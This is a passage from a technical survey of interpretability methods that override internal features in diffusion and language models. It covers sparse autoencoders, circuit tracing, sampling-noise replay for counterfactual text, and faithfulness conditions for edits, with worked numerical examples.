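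Newer methods replace the fixed list of objects with large pretrained models that connect images and text. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one such method and tests it on image classifiers. In the early layers, even a random baseline scored higher than in other layers, probably because the available concepts do not suit the neurons there. A wider vocabulary does not help if a channel responds to something people have no word for.

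Researchers have also applied both halves of GAN Dissection to diffusion models. *ConceptAttention* (2025) compares internal features with labelled regions of images, without overriding anything. The features matched the regions best when they came from the middle of the denoising process and from several layers together. A researcher therefore has to choose a time step as well as a layer.

*Finding NeMo* (2024) switches neurons off to find out which ones cause a diffusion model to reproduce images from its training data. Randomly switching off half of the neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the model from reproducing these images, but it lowered their quality and made some collapse completely, especially when the neurons were in early layers. The search therefore concentrated on the value layers of the model's attention mechanism.

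## Overriding features during the steps of a diffusion model

A GAN computes each channel once per image. A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, so over 50 steps each channel is computed 50 times, and each result is a separate internal variable. To define an override, a researcher has to specify the steps as well as the channels and their new values. The choice of steps matters even if the latent noise is fixed, because a change at one step alters the grid that all later steps receive.

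### From one step to the finished image

A DDIM step again has the form x_(t−1) = m × x_t + n × e(x_t), with e as the network's noise estimate. If an override changes the estimate by δ at one step, the next grid changes by n × δ. This is the direct change. The original and overridden runs then enter the following step with grids that differ by some amount d, and they leave it with a difference of

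m × d + n × [e(x_t + d) − e(x_t)]

The first term rescales the existing difference. The second term is the network's response to the altered grid, which can enlarge or shrink the difference.

In the single-pixel example from earlier sections, lowering the noise estimate from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the pixel from 1.1 to about 1.19. Suppose one more step finishes the image, with m = 1.25 and n = −0.75, and the network again estimates the noise as half the pixel value. The original run ends at 0.96 and the overridden run at 1.04, a difference of 0.08.

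To find out what the last step did to the difference, the researcher can repeat the overridden run but give the last step the noise estimate saved from the original run. Rescaling alone then produces a difference of 0.12, so the network's response had reduced the difference by about 0.04. If the network's estimate fell by half of any rise in the pixel, its response would have increased the difference to 0.15.

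The same override has a different effect at each step:

| Steps at which the estimate is lowered by 0.2 | Final pixel | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
| First | 1.04 | +0.08 |
| Last | 1.11 | +0.15 |
| Both | 1.19 | +0.23 |

The two effects add up here because the estimate is proportional to the pixel value. In a real network they usually don't, because the second override acts on a grid that the first has already changed. A researcher who applies an override over several steps also has to say whether she fixed the new values in advance or calculated them from the altered run, as with "lower by 0.2".

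A real network estimates the noise at each pixel from the surrounding grid, so the effect of an override can spread. An early override in one corner may change the opposite corner by the end. The effect of an override at the last step can spread only through the remaining layers of that pass.

### Bottleneck edits

Much of this work starts from *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh, 2022), which edits images through the bottleneck of a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry finer detail past the bottleneck.

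*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a method that recovers a starting noise grid from a real image by DDIM inversion, then reruns the sampler from that grid. During an editing interval, which covers the steps that form the image's high-level content, the method adds a vector for the desired attribute to the bottleneck activations.

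The DDIM formula uses the noise estimate twice, once to calculate the clean image c and once to add back a smaller amount of noise. Kwon and colleagues used the altered estimate only for c:

x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) × c(altered) + √(1 − a_(t−1)) × e(original)

If the altered estimate went into both terms, a change of δ would change the next grid by

−√a_(t−1) × √(1 − a_t) / √a_t × δ + √(1 − a_(t−1)) × δ

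Neighbouring steps have nearly equal values of a, so the two parts nearly cancel. For example, if a rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the first part is −0.721 × δ and the second is +0.693 × δ, leaving −0.028 × δ. Altering only the first term makes the direct change about 25 times as large.

This amplification requires running the network twice at every step, once with the override and once without. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) compared example images by eye and found that adding a larger vector in both terms gave very similar edits.

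The version with both terms is also easier to interpret as a counterfactual, because it replaces the bottleneck activations and lets everything else follow its usual rules. The one-term version also changes the sampler, which normally uses a single noise estimate per step. As *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) explains, the full method adds random noise during a last interval of steps, after the edit has ended, and this noise also has to be the same in both runs.

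### Sparse autoencoders

Kwon and colleagues needed a vector for each attribute they wanted to edit. A *sparse autoencoder*, the auxiliary network mentioned in the previous section, produces thousands of candidate vectors without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned vector and adds up the results:

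activation ≈ s_1 × f_1 + s_2 × f_2 + ... + s_k × f_k

Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original activation. The learned vectors f are called *features*, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as sunglasses or a tiger's fur.

The researcher switches a feature on by adding a multiple of f to the activation, and switches it off by subtracting the feature's current coefficient times f. She edits the original activation instead of replacing it with the decoder's output, because the autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly and its output would introduce an error unrelated to the feature.

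### One-step generation in SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs one to four steps. The training used 1.5 million prompts, with the model set to one step. For each of four blocks in the network, an autoencoder learned 5,120 features from vectors of 1,280 numbers. Because there is only one step, an override can affect later layers but not later steps.

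A block in this model adds an update to a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, so a researcher can limit an override to part of the image by adding the feature only at chosen locations. In examples from the larger SDXL model, Surkov and colleagues applied a tiger-texture feature to a pirate's face and to all of a cat except its ears.

They also measured how local such changes are. They took images that strongly activated a feature and strengthened or weakened it in proportion to its existing activation. This leaves locations where the feature is inactive untouched, so any change there spread from elsewhere. For each pixel, they added up the differences in the three colour values, giving a maximum of 765. For one of the late blocks, strengthening features changed pixels in active areas by 99 on average and pixels elsewhere by 35. For an early block that influences composition, the figures were 129 and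 106. (The caption has the two areas the other way round, but only this order fits their conclusion that the late blocks act locally.)

To measure causal strength, Surkov and colleagues used the early block, whose features have large visible effects. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature after seeing images that activated it weakly and strongly. They then generated an image from an empty prompt and a fixed seed, with this feature switched on and the block's other features switched off. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scored how well the image fitted the caption:

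| Image compared with the caption | Mean CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| Empty prompt, feature switched on | 0.19 |
| Ordinary images that strongly activate the feature | 0.21 |
| Image generated from the caption itself | 0.25 |

Surkov and colleagues used the random images as a baseline and the images generated from captions as an upper bound for the 0.21, but both also help in judging the 0.19. The overridden images score a little over halfway from the baseline to the upper bound. This is good evidence that the features can produce what their captions describe. The score does not show how much each override changed its image, because it compares the result only with the caption. A closer control would be the empty-prompt image with all the block's features off, including the one under test.

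In another test, Surkov and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same noise but had prompts differing in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved features from the pig in one run into the other run, which is hybridization between two prompts instead of two noise values. From a larger set, they kept 296 pairs in nine categories of edit after checking that both images and their object masks were correct. They measured how far each result moved towards the new prompt and how much the whole image changed, but they did not separately measure change outside the mask. Features allowed finer control over the transfer than individual neurons did.

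The features also worked without further training in the larger SDXL model, which takes around 25 steps. Starting an override later preserved more of the original image, and features from the late "style" block took effect later than those from the composition block.

SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, so the network runs with and without the prompt at each step. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the tiger texture to both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it only to the run with the prompt. This is because the sampler uses u + w × (c − u), where u is the estimate without the prompt, c is the estimate with it and w is the guidance scale. Shifting both estimates by δ shifts the result by only δ, while shifting c alone shifts it by w × δ. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other, which worked best,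 shifts the result by (2w − 1) × δ. With w = 7.5, the three shifts are δ, 7.5 × δ and 14 × δ.

### Composition, style and texture over 50 steps

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied the timing of overrides. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step DDIM process in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then overrode features in the U-Net's bottleneck during about the first 20 steps, the next 20 or the last 10.

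One kind of override was meant to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening the object's features there and weakening them everywhere else. Tinaz and colleagues describe this as setting the coefficients to a chosen value inside the quarter and to zero outside. But their formula for the activations adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the features, which gives the same result only for particular starting values.

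The experiment tested ten objects in all four quarters of the image at each stage. An image counted as a success if a segmentation model found the object's centre in the intended quarter, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance.

The other kind of override added a cartoon, beach or painting feature everywhere in the image. Tinaz and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts and counted a success whenever the image's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all. They also calculated LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical images:

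| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Style score rose | Average rise | LPIPS after style override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Early overrides changed the composition. They could move an object, but adding a style feature rearranged the scene without giving it the style. In the middle stage, style overrides worked and objects stayed where they were. An attempt to put a book in the top left corner turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book in the picture remained in place. Overrides in the final stage changed only minor texture. The 78 per cent in the last row is less impressive given that random changes would raise the score about half of the time.

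The comparisons of images before and after an override imply that both runs started from the same noise. Tinaz and colleagues did not measure changes outside the target quarter. They mention examples in which other objects, such as a flower, stayed the same, but the position of one object's centre does not show whether the rest of the picture changed. LPIPS covers the whole image, so it suits style overrides, which have no target region.

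The stages also differed in length and in the strength of the overrides. The final stage had half as many steps as the others, and the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Tinaz and colleagues think the early overrides needed so much strength because information bypassed them through the skip connections and the run without the prompt. For the cartoon feature, they tried a wide range of strengths, and neither early nor final overrides produced a consistent cartoon style at any of them. The evidence that the middle stage is special is therefore stronger for style than for composition. A cleaner test of timing would use the same number of steps at each stage and a range of strengths for both kinds of override.

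Before overriding any features, Tinaz and colleagues used them to predict where objects would appear in images generated from 5,000 prompts. Even during the first step, when the model's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable, the predicted and actual areas overlapped with an average IoU of about 0.26. Predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off. The features thus predicted the layout best in the stages when overriding them no longer moved objects.

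### Tracing circuits in FLUX.1

Many newer image models use transformers instead of U-Nets. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies one of them, FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image in four steps. The model's earlier blocks process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The paper searches for *circuits*, groups of connected features that the model uses to compute something.

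They used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they model what the layer computes. To trace a circuit, they choose one target feature at one layer, position and step, and then proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Treat attention weights and the scaling inside normalisation layers as constants, and replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder plus the transcoder's recorded error. On this prompt, the output stays the same.
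3. Calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to the target, then how much still earlier features contribute to those, and keep the strongest connections.

The resulting graph of contributions may mispredict the effect of an override, because changing a feature can also change the attention weights that the graph treats as constant. Mazur and colleagues therefore removed features one at a time in the original model and measured how other features changed. On 30 targets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.66 for smaller graphs and 0.69 for larger ones. The graphs are a useful guide to which features matter, but individual connections can be wrong.

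They also checked the circuits by overriding features and looking at the resulting images. In ten experiments, people labelled 4,099 items without knowing which override had been used. An item was usually an altered image beside the unaltered one from the same seed. Three people judged the images in five of the experiments, and one person judged them in the other five.

Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of text features for "cat" by −30, using 12 prompts with three seeds each. Doing this during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of the 36 images, while doing it during the last two removed it from none. In the graphs, the text stream's share of all contributions similarly fell from 90 per cent at the first step to 5 per cent at the last. Multiplying by −30 is much more drastic than switching a feature off (multiplying by zero). It also has little effect on a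 feature that is barely active, which could partly explain why the late override removed no cats.

The most careful comparison involved objects that the model tends to draw in their usual colour, such as a white stop sign that comes out red. Mazur and colleagues overrode an image feature for red, either alone or with three text features. They chose these three in different ways and generated 240 images for each:

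| Features overridden | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and three that usually activate with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The features from the graph destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model judged the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. The graph's features destroyed a blue strawberry with all 30 seeds, and those 30 cases account for nearly all the objects they destroyed. On two other models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph did better on both measures, but only the vision-language model judged those images.

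Mazur and colleagues recorded side effects as labels rather than measuring pixels outside a target region. In one test, they tried to remove reflections from water and other surfaces, using 17 prompts with five seeds each. Overriding a feature in layer 11 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images, and the surface stayed intact in 38 of them. When they overrode a similar feature in layer 12, the surface stayed intact in only 18 of 48 images. The layer 11 feature had appeared in the graph as the main source of the layer 12 feature.

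This test included a control for the transcoder's errors. Mazur and colleagues compute a feature's layer with the transcoder whenever they override the feature, so these errors could alter an image even if the feature had no effect. When they overrode two unimportant features in layer 11 at the same strength, the person judging the 85 images saw no change in any of them. At least in that layer, the visible changes came from the chosen feature rather than from the transcoder's errors.

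Overrides didn't always have the intended effect. When Mazur and colleagues strengthened red features that had appeared in the graph for a blue object, the object turned red in 25 per cent of images and its surroundings turned red in 62.5 per cent. In another experiment, the prompts specified a room without a cat, but the model usually drew a cat anyway. Strengthening the features for emptiness raised the share of images without a cat only from 9 to 12.5 per cent, while overriding the cat features removed the cat every time.

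Mazur and colleagues found these cases by browsing about 2,000 features, building about 150 graphs, and keeping the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis. The experiments therefore support the chosen circuits but don't show how often a graph for a randomly chosen feature would lead to a successful override.

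## Overriding internals in a language model while replaying its sampling noise

An override in a language model can change a text directly, by altering the token probabilities at a position, and indirectly, because once one token changes, all later probabilities depend on the new token. This makes a counterfactual text harder to interpret than a counterfactual image, though no harder to generate.

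The researcher starts with a text and the Gumbel noise for each position, which she has recorded or recovered by hindsight sampling. She changes an activation or a weight and regenerates the text from the same prompt. At each position, the sampler adds the original noise to the logits that the changed model computes from the new text generated so far.

Replaying the noise doesn't require storing it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the Gumbel numbers when they need them. In PyTorch, each state takes up 16 integers, so a 500-token text requires 8,000 integers instead of 50 million Gumbel numbers. A single seed is not enough if the rerun starts in the middle of the text, because the generator would begin with the numbers for the first position.

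### Single texts and averages

Researchers usually test an edited language model by generating many texts with it and many with the original, then comparing averages. If both models use the same sampling noise, each text from the edited model has a counterpart from the original, so researchers can also see which texts changed.

Shared noise also makes it easier to detect a difference between the averages. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, and an edit raises this to 0.7. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the runs with and without the edit use independent noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. If they share Gumbel noise, every draw that gave a correct answer before the edit still gives one afterwards. The scores then differ in only 10 per cent of draws, and the variance is 0.1 − 0.1²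 = 0.09. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05, the researcher needs 180 pairs of runs with independent noise but only 36 with shared noise.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove the general relation:

variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the two scores under shared noise

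In the example, the covariance is 0.18. Shared noise helps whenever the covariance is positive, that is, when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by swapping whole models instead of editing one. They compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40 per cent fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy with an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75 per cent for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were uncorrelated. An edited model usually resembles the original, so sharing noise should help more when comparing those two than when comparing most pairs of models. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can calculate the difference directly from the probabilities, without sampling.

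The average difference is the same with shared and independent noise, but other statistics, such as how often one model beats the other, can differ. In the yes-or-no example with independent noise, the edited model beats the original in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 per cent of pairs and loses in 18 per cent. With shared noise, it wins in 10 per cent and never loses. Sharing noise can also change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from six versions of Llama. With independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself, but with shared noise the full model came first alone. A researcher who reports how often an edit makes answers better or worse should therefore also report whether the runs shared their noise.

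### Changing weights and changing activations

A weight edit changes the computation a model performs at every position of every text, but a researcher can limit an activation override to one layer, one position or one text. Some overrides are equivalent to weight edits. For example, adding the same vector to a layer's output at every position has exactly the same effect as changing the layer's bias.

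Overriding an activation at one position can affect later positions even if the token at that position stays the same, because attention carries information forward. The researcher therefore has to specify whether she overrides activations in the prompt as well as in the generated text.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and LLaMA3-8b, a newer and larger model from Meta:

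| Edit | What it changes | Model | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Weights in feed-forward layers | GPT2-XL | The Louvre is in Rome, or koalas live in New Zealand |
| Gender steering | Activations in one layer | Both | Activations for male biographies resemble those for female ones |
| Honesty steering | Activations in attention layers | LLaMA3-8b | More truthful text |
| Instruction tuning | Weights throughout the model | LLaMA3-8b | The model follows instructions |

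Ravfogel and colleagues could not get MEMIT, a method for changing single facts, to work on LLaMA3-8b, so they applied both MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL. For gender steering, they used 15,000 pairs of professors' biographies to calculate a linear transformation that gives the activations for men the same mean and covariance as those for women. They applied it at every step of generation.

### Side effects on Wikipedia sentences

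An edit about the Louvre should not affect a sentence about a moth. To look for such side effects, Ravfogel and colleagues had the original model continue the first five words of random English Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. For each pair of original and edited models, they generated 500 continuations, recovered the noise behind them and replayed it in the edited model.

They measured the change by normalised edit distance, which is based on the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. A distance of 0 means the texts are identical. They treated any other distance as a side effect, because the prompts had nothing to do with the edits.

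MEMIT had smaller side effects than steering or instruction tuning, with a distance of 10 to 15 per cent for both the Louvre and koala edits. This doesn't show that weight edits are more precise than activation edits, because instruction tuning also changes weights, and MEMIT had the much narrower aim of changing one fact.

The amount of change varied between texts, so a distance of 10 to 15 per cent does not describe every one. Ravfogel and colleagues published five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each edited model. Of the ten pairs for MEMIT, eight were identical and the other two diverged partway through. None of the 20 pairs for the other edits was identical.

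In one of the two exceptions, the original model wrote that a species was native to south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America. After the koala edit, the model wrote that the species was native to south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy. This may be a real side effect of the edit, which also concerned where an animal lives.

The figure for honesty steering may include the effects of instruction tuning as well as steering. The published model that Ravfogel and colleagues used has "instruct" in its name, but the sampled original texts are the same as those for gender steering, which started from LLaMA3-8b.

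Edit distance also does not measure differences in meaning. In one pair, the original model wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the instruction-tuned model wrongly described him as a politician. The distance would be the same if one of the descriptions were true. McNichols and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between a similarity score based on edit distance and teachers' ratings of how similar two texts were.

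### Moving the Louvre to Rome

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They prompted the original GPT2-XL with 13 openings such as "The Louvre Museum in" and kept 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. With the noise replayed in the edited model, 41 of the counterfactuals (54.6 per cent) placed the Louvre in Rome and 34 (45.4 per cent) still mentioned Paris.

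The edit probably worked better than the 54.6 per cent suggests. Three of the 13 prompts already contain "Paris", as in "Paris is home to museums such as". The model does not regenerate the prompt, so these sentences mention Paris regardless of the edit.

Choosing sentences that mention Paris also selects noise that favours Paris. Suppose the original model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "Rome" otherwise, and the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.3. With fresh noise, the edited model would write "Paris" 30 per cent of the time. Replaying the noise from texts that originally said "Paris" raises this to 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the original probability were 0.9, the figure would be 33 per cent, so the effect matters most for sentences in which the original model was unsure. The 45.4 per cent therefore applies only to these particular sentences. Measuring how often the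 edited model places the Louvre in Paris would require sampling it with fresh noise.

Other details often changed along with the city. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to accidental associations in the model. But a pope is a more plausible founder for a museum in Rome than in Paris, so some of these changes follow from the new city. A version that replaced only the word "Paris" would be closer to the original but less coherent.

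### How an extra word shifts the noise

If a text says "Rome" instead of "Paris", the model is more likely to mention the Tiber later and less likely to mention the Seine. Inserting or deleting a token causes a further problem, because the noise is tied to positions rather than words.

Suppose a model writes "Anna lives in Rome with cats", with one token per word. It considers Rome and Paris equally likely, and also cats and dogs, so the noise alone decides between them. An override then makes the model write "now" as the second word and changes none of its other preferences. Each later word moves one position to the right:

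| Choice | Original position and noise | New position and noise |
|---|---|---|
| City | 4: Rome 1.4, Paris 0.2 | 5: Rome −0.3, Paris 0.8 |
| Pet | 6: cats 1.1, dogs 0.3 | 7: cats −0.2, dogs 0.6 |

The counterfactual is "Anna now lives in Paris with dogs". The city and the pet changed even though the override did not affect the model's preference for either. The noise that had selected "Rome" now applies to "in", and the noise that had selected "cats" now applies to "with". The original text had no seventh position, so the noise for "dogs" is new.

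Turning the first sentence into the second takes one insertion and two replacements. The longer sentence has seven words, so the distance is 3/7, or 0.43. If the noise had moved along with the words, the result would have been "Anna now lives in Rome with cats", at a distance of 1/7, or 0.14. A researcher could realign the noise this way, but she would need a rule for deciding which words correspond, and the result would no longer be what the program would have written with its original noise.

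### How much of the edit distance is drift

This drift can account for most of the edit distance. Suppose an edit has a 1 per cent chance of changing the next token at each position where the text still matches the original, and that everything after the first change is different. Then 78 per cent of 25-token texts remain identical, and on average 12 per cent of all positions come at or after the first change. The edit distance is therefore about 12 per cent, although the edit directly changes only 1 per cent of tokens.

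The 12 per cent is within the range that Ravfogel and colleagues report for MEMIT, and the 78 per cent is close to their eight identical pairs out of ten. Ten pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, and later words sometimes match again by chance. But the calculation shows that their result is compatible with a very small direct effect. It also shows that edit distances for texts of different lengths are not comparable, since the same edit would give a distance of about 80 per cent with 500 tokens.

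Text that drifts after an edit is still the correct counterfactual, because the drift is a real consequence of the edit. Drift becomes a problem when researchers use edit distance to judge how precise the edit was. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly, but their measure does not separate the edit's direct effect from the later changes it causes.

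To measure the direct effect alone, the researcher can give the edited model the original text up to each position and check which token it produces next with the original noise. Because the context and noise are unchanged, only the edit to the weights can change the token. She can report the share of tokens that change in this test alongside the ordinary edit distance. The position of the first change is also useful to report, since the texts are identical up to that point.

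### Changing a word instead of the model

Chatzi and colleagues changed a word in the text, then replayed the sampling noise through the unmodified model. Their experiments show how far texts drift after a single change.

In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for the Golden Isle. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed. Lyra loses everything she loves, while Maeve gets her wish for her lost love to return.

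When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, the story stayed the same until its last few words. Unlike in the example with Anna, this deletion did not shift the noise, because their method replaces the beginning of the text as a whole and then continues with the noise for the next step of the original run. The noise still shifts if the model itself adds or leaves out a word later.

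In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 questions with Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then had the model regenerate everything after it. On average, the regenerated text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise. This held for both models, at different temperatures and when the sampler chose only among the most probable tokens. In a separate comparison with Llama, replay also kept the text closer to the original under inverse-CDF sampling, but it was closer still under Gumbel-max.

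A similar test could provide a baseline for model edits. The researcher would change one random token in each text, replay the noise in the unedited model and measure the distance between the new text and the original. If an edited model's texts differ from the originals by no more than this, the distance is little evidence that the edit did more than change a word somewhere. The baseline has to use the same model, prompts and text length as the test of the edit, so researchers can't simply subtract the results of Chatzi and colleagues from those of Ravfogel and colleagues.

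Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They had the models invent census records for fictional people, which gave 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Each record listed attributes in a fixed order, with sex and race before occupation and income. They changed each person's sex and measured the direct and total effects on income. For the direct effect, they kept the other attributes listed before income fixed. For the total effect, they let the model rewrite the attributes between sex and income as well.

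With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the two groups would have missed this. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect, partly because a person's occupation can change too. Misaligned noise may also contribute, because a longer job title moves the income to later positions with different noise. This cannot happen when the attributes before the income are fixed.

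### Replaying the meaning of an action

Replay can also go wrong when the same token means different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing a text adventure in which it meets a bear in a forest. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it answers "2". The researcher asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the others are cautious.

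Replaying the noise favours the token "2", so a cautious choice in the forest becomes a reason to expect a reckless one in the jungle. Pona and colleagues propose to carry over a category that describes the action, such as "cautious" or "courageous", instead of the token. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the category of the observed action.
2. Use this noise to calculate the probability of each category in the new situation.
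3. Divide each category's probability among its actions, in proportion to the probabilities that the model itself gives them.

Suppose the model chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the forest, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the jungle. Caution then has a probability of 0.6 in the forest and 0.5 in the jungle. If Gumbel-max also selects the category, a model that was cautious in the forest remains cautious with probability 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. Suppose also that the cautious options in the jungle are to climb a tree and to run away:

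| Option in the jungle | Model's own probability | Token replay | Replay of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: climb a tree | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2: face the lion | 0.50 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3: run away | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

Token replay is certain to produce option 2, because its probability rises by a larger factor from the forest to the jungle than any other option's.

Pona and colleagues illustrate their method with scenes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with multiple-choice actions, and measure its performance on two text-generation tasks. For the first, they repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies. For the second, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from online comments. They defined the categories either in advance, as professions or emotions, or by asking a language model to find them. The table shows how often the most probable category after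 the change differed from the original one:

| Test | Categories | Token replay | Replay of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender steering, GPT2-XL | Professions | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Gender steering, GPT2-XL | Found by a language model | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Changed word, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Changed word, GPT2-XL | Found by a language model | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Changed word, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 0.37 | 0.05 |
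| Changed word, Llama-3.2-1B | Found by a language model | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The method did not simply undo the steering, since the new biographies contained a similar mix of male and female pronouns under both kinds of replay. But it is designed to preserve the category, so the low rates mainly show that it works as intended, not that token replay gives wrong answers about the effect of an override. In one biography that Ravfogel and colleagues published, gender steering turned a professor of education into a professor of microbiology. A method that keeps the profession fixed would tend to hide this change from a researcher looking for side effects.

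The answer also depends on the categories. Hiding in the forest can be classed as cautious, but also as staying put. If the categories are "stays" and "leaves", the model stays in the forest with probability 0.7, by facing the bear or hiding. It stays in the jungle with probability 0.5, and can do so only by facing the lion. A model that hid from the bear would then face the lion with probability 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, instead of 0.17. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that suitable categories can be difficult to define, and advise against making them too broad or too narrow. Researchers must also choose how noise selects a category, because the model's code only specifies how to select tokens.

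## Checking whether the model could have produced the altered state and output

A unit-level counterfactual shows what the overridden model produces, even if the original model could never produce it. A researcher who wants to learn how the original model works needs to know whether that model could have produced the result. If an override gives a channel a value it never takes in the original model, a strange picture may show only how the later layers behave on strange inputs. The researcher can check the output, the internal state that led to it, or both.

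### Faithful overrides, disentangled changes and modular groups

Besserve and colleagues define three properties for this purpose. They start from the set of all outputs that the original generator can produce from any value of the latent noise. An override is *faithful* if it turns every output in this set into an output that is also in the set.

*Intrinsic disentanglement* is a property of a change to the outputs, such as turning everyone's hair blond. Let v be the values of the internal variables, and let g̃ be the part of the network that computes the output from v. A change T, which must turn possible outputs into possible outputs, is intrinsically disentangled with respect to a group of variables E if

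T(g̃(v)) = g̃(T′(v))

for all values v that the generator can produce, where T′ alters only the variables in E. In other words, changing the hair in the finished picture has the same result as changing only the group E inside the network.

Researchers usually call a generator disentangled if separate latent numbers control separate features of the image. The latent numbers are statistically independent, so the features they control must be too. This definition doesn't suit features such as skin and hair colour, which are correlated in photographs of people. Internal variables can depend on the same latent numbers, so a generator can reproduce the correlation and still let a researcher change one feature at a time.

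A group of variables is *modular* if every combination of values it can take occurs together with every combination the remaining variables can take. If the hair channels had three possible settings and all the other channels together had four, modularity would require each of the twelve pairs to occur for some value of the noise. Any override of a modular group is faithful as long as the group can take the new values.

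Besserve and colleagues prove that an override is faithful exactly when the change it makes to the outputs is intrinsically disentangled. The proof is short because an override of E alters only E by construction, and the only other requirement for disentanglement is that the results are possible outputs, which is the definition of faithfulness. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that looking for clean, separate edits is the same as looking for overrides that stay within the model's range.

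### A sufficient condition that dense networks rarely meet

It is seldom practical to check every output, so Besserve and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees faithfulness. It has two parts:

- The replacement values are ones that the group takes in ordinary runs.
- No latent number influences both the group and the remaining variables.

Suppose one set of latent numbers, A, determines the remaining variables and another set, B, determines the group. The replacement values occur naturally, so some setting of B produces them. Given that setting of B and the original setting of A, the unmodified generator computes exactly the altered state. If the group contains several channels, their replacement values have to occur together in a single run, as they do in hybridization.

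Most trained generators fail the second part of the condition. They usually begin with a fully connected layer, where every activation depends on every latent number, so all later channels share the same latent ancestors.

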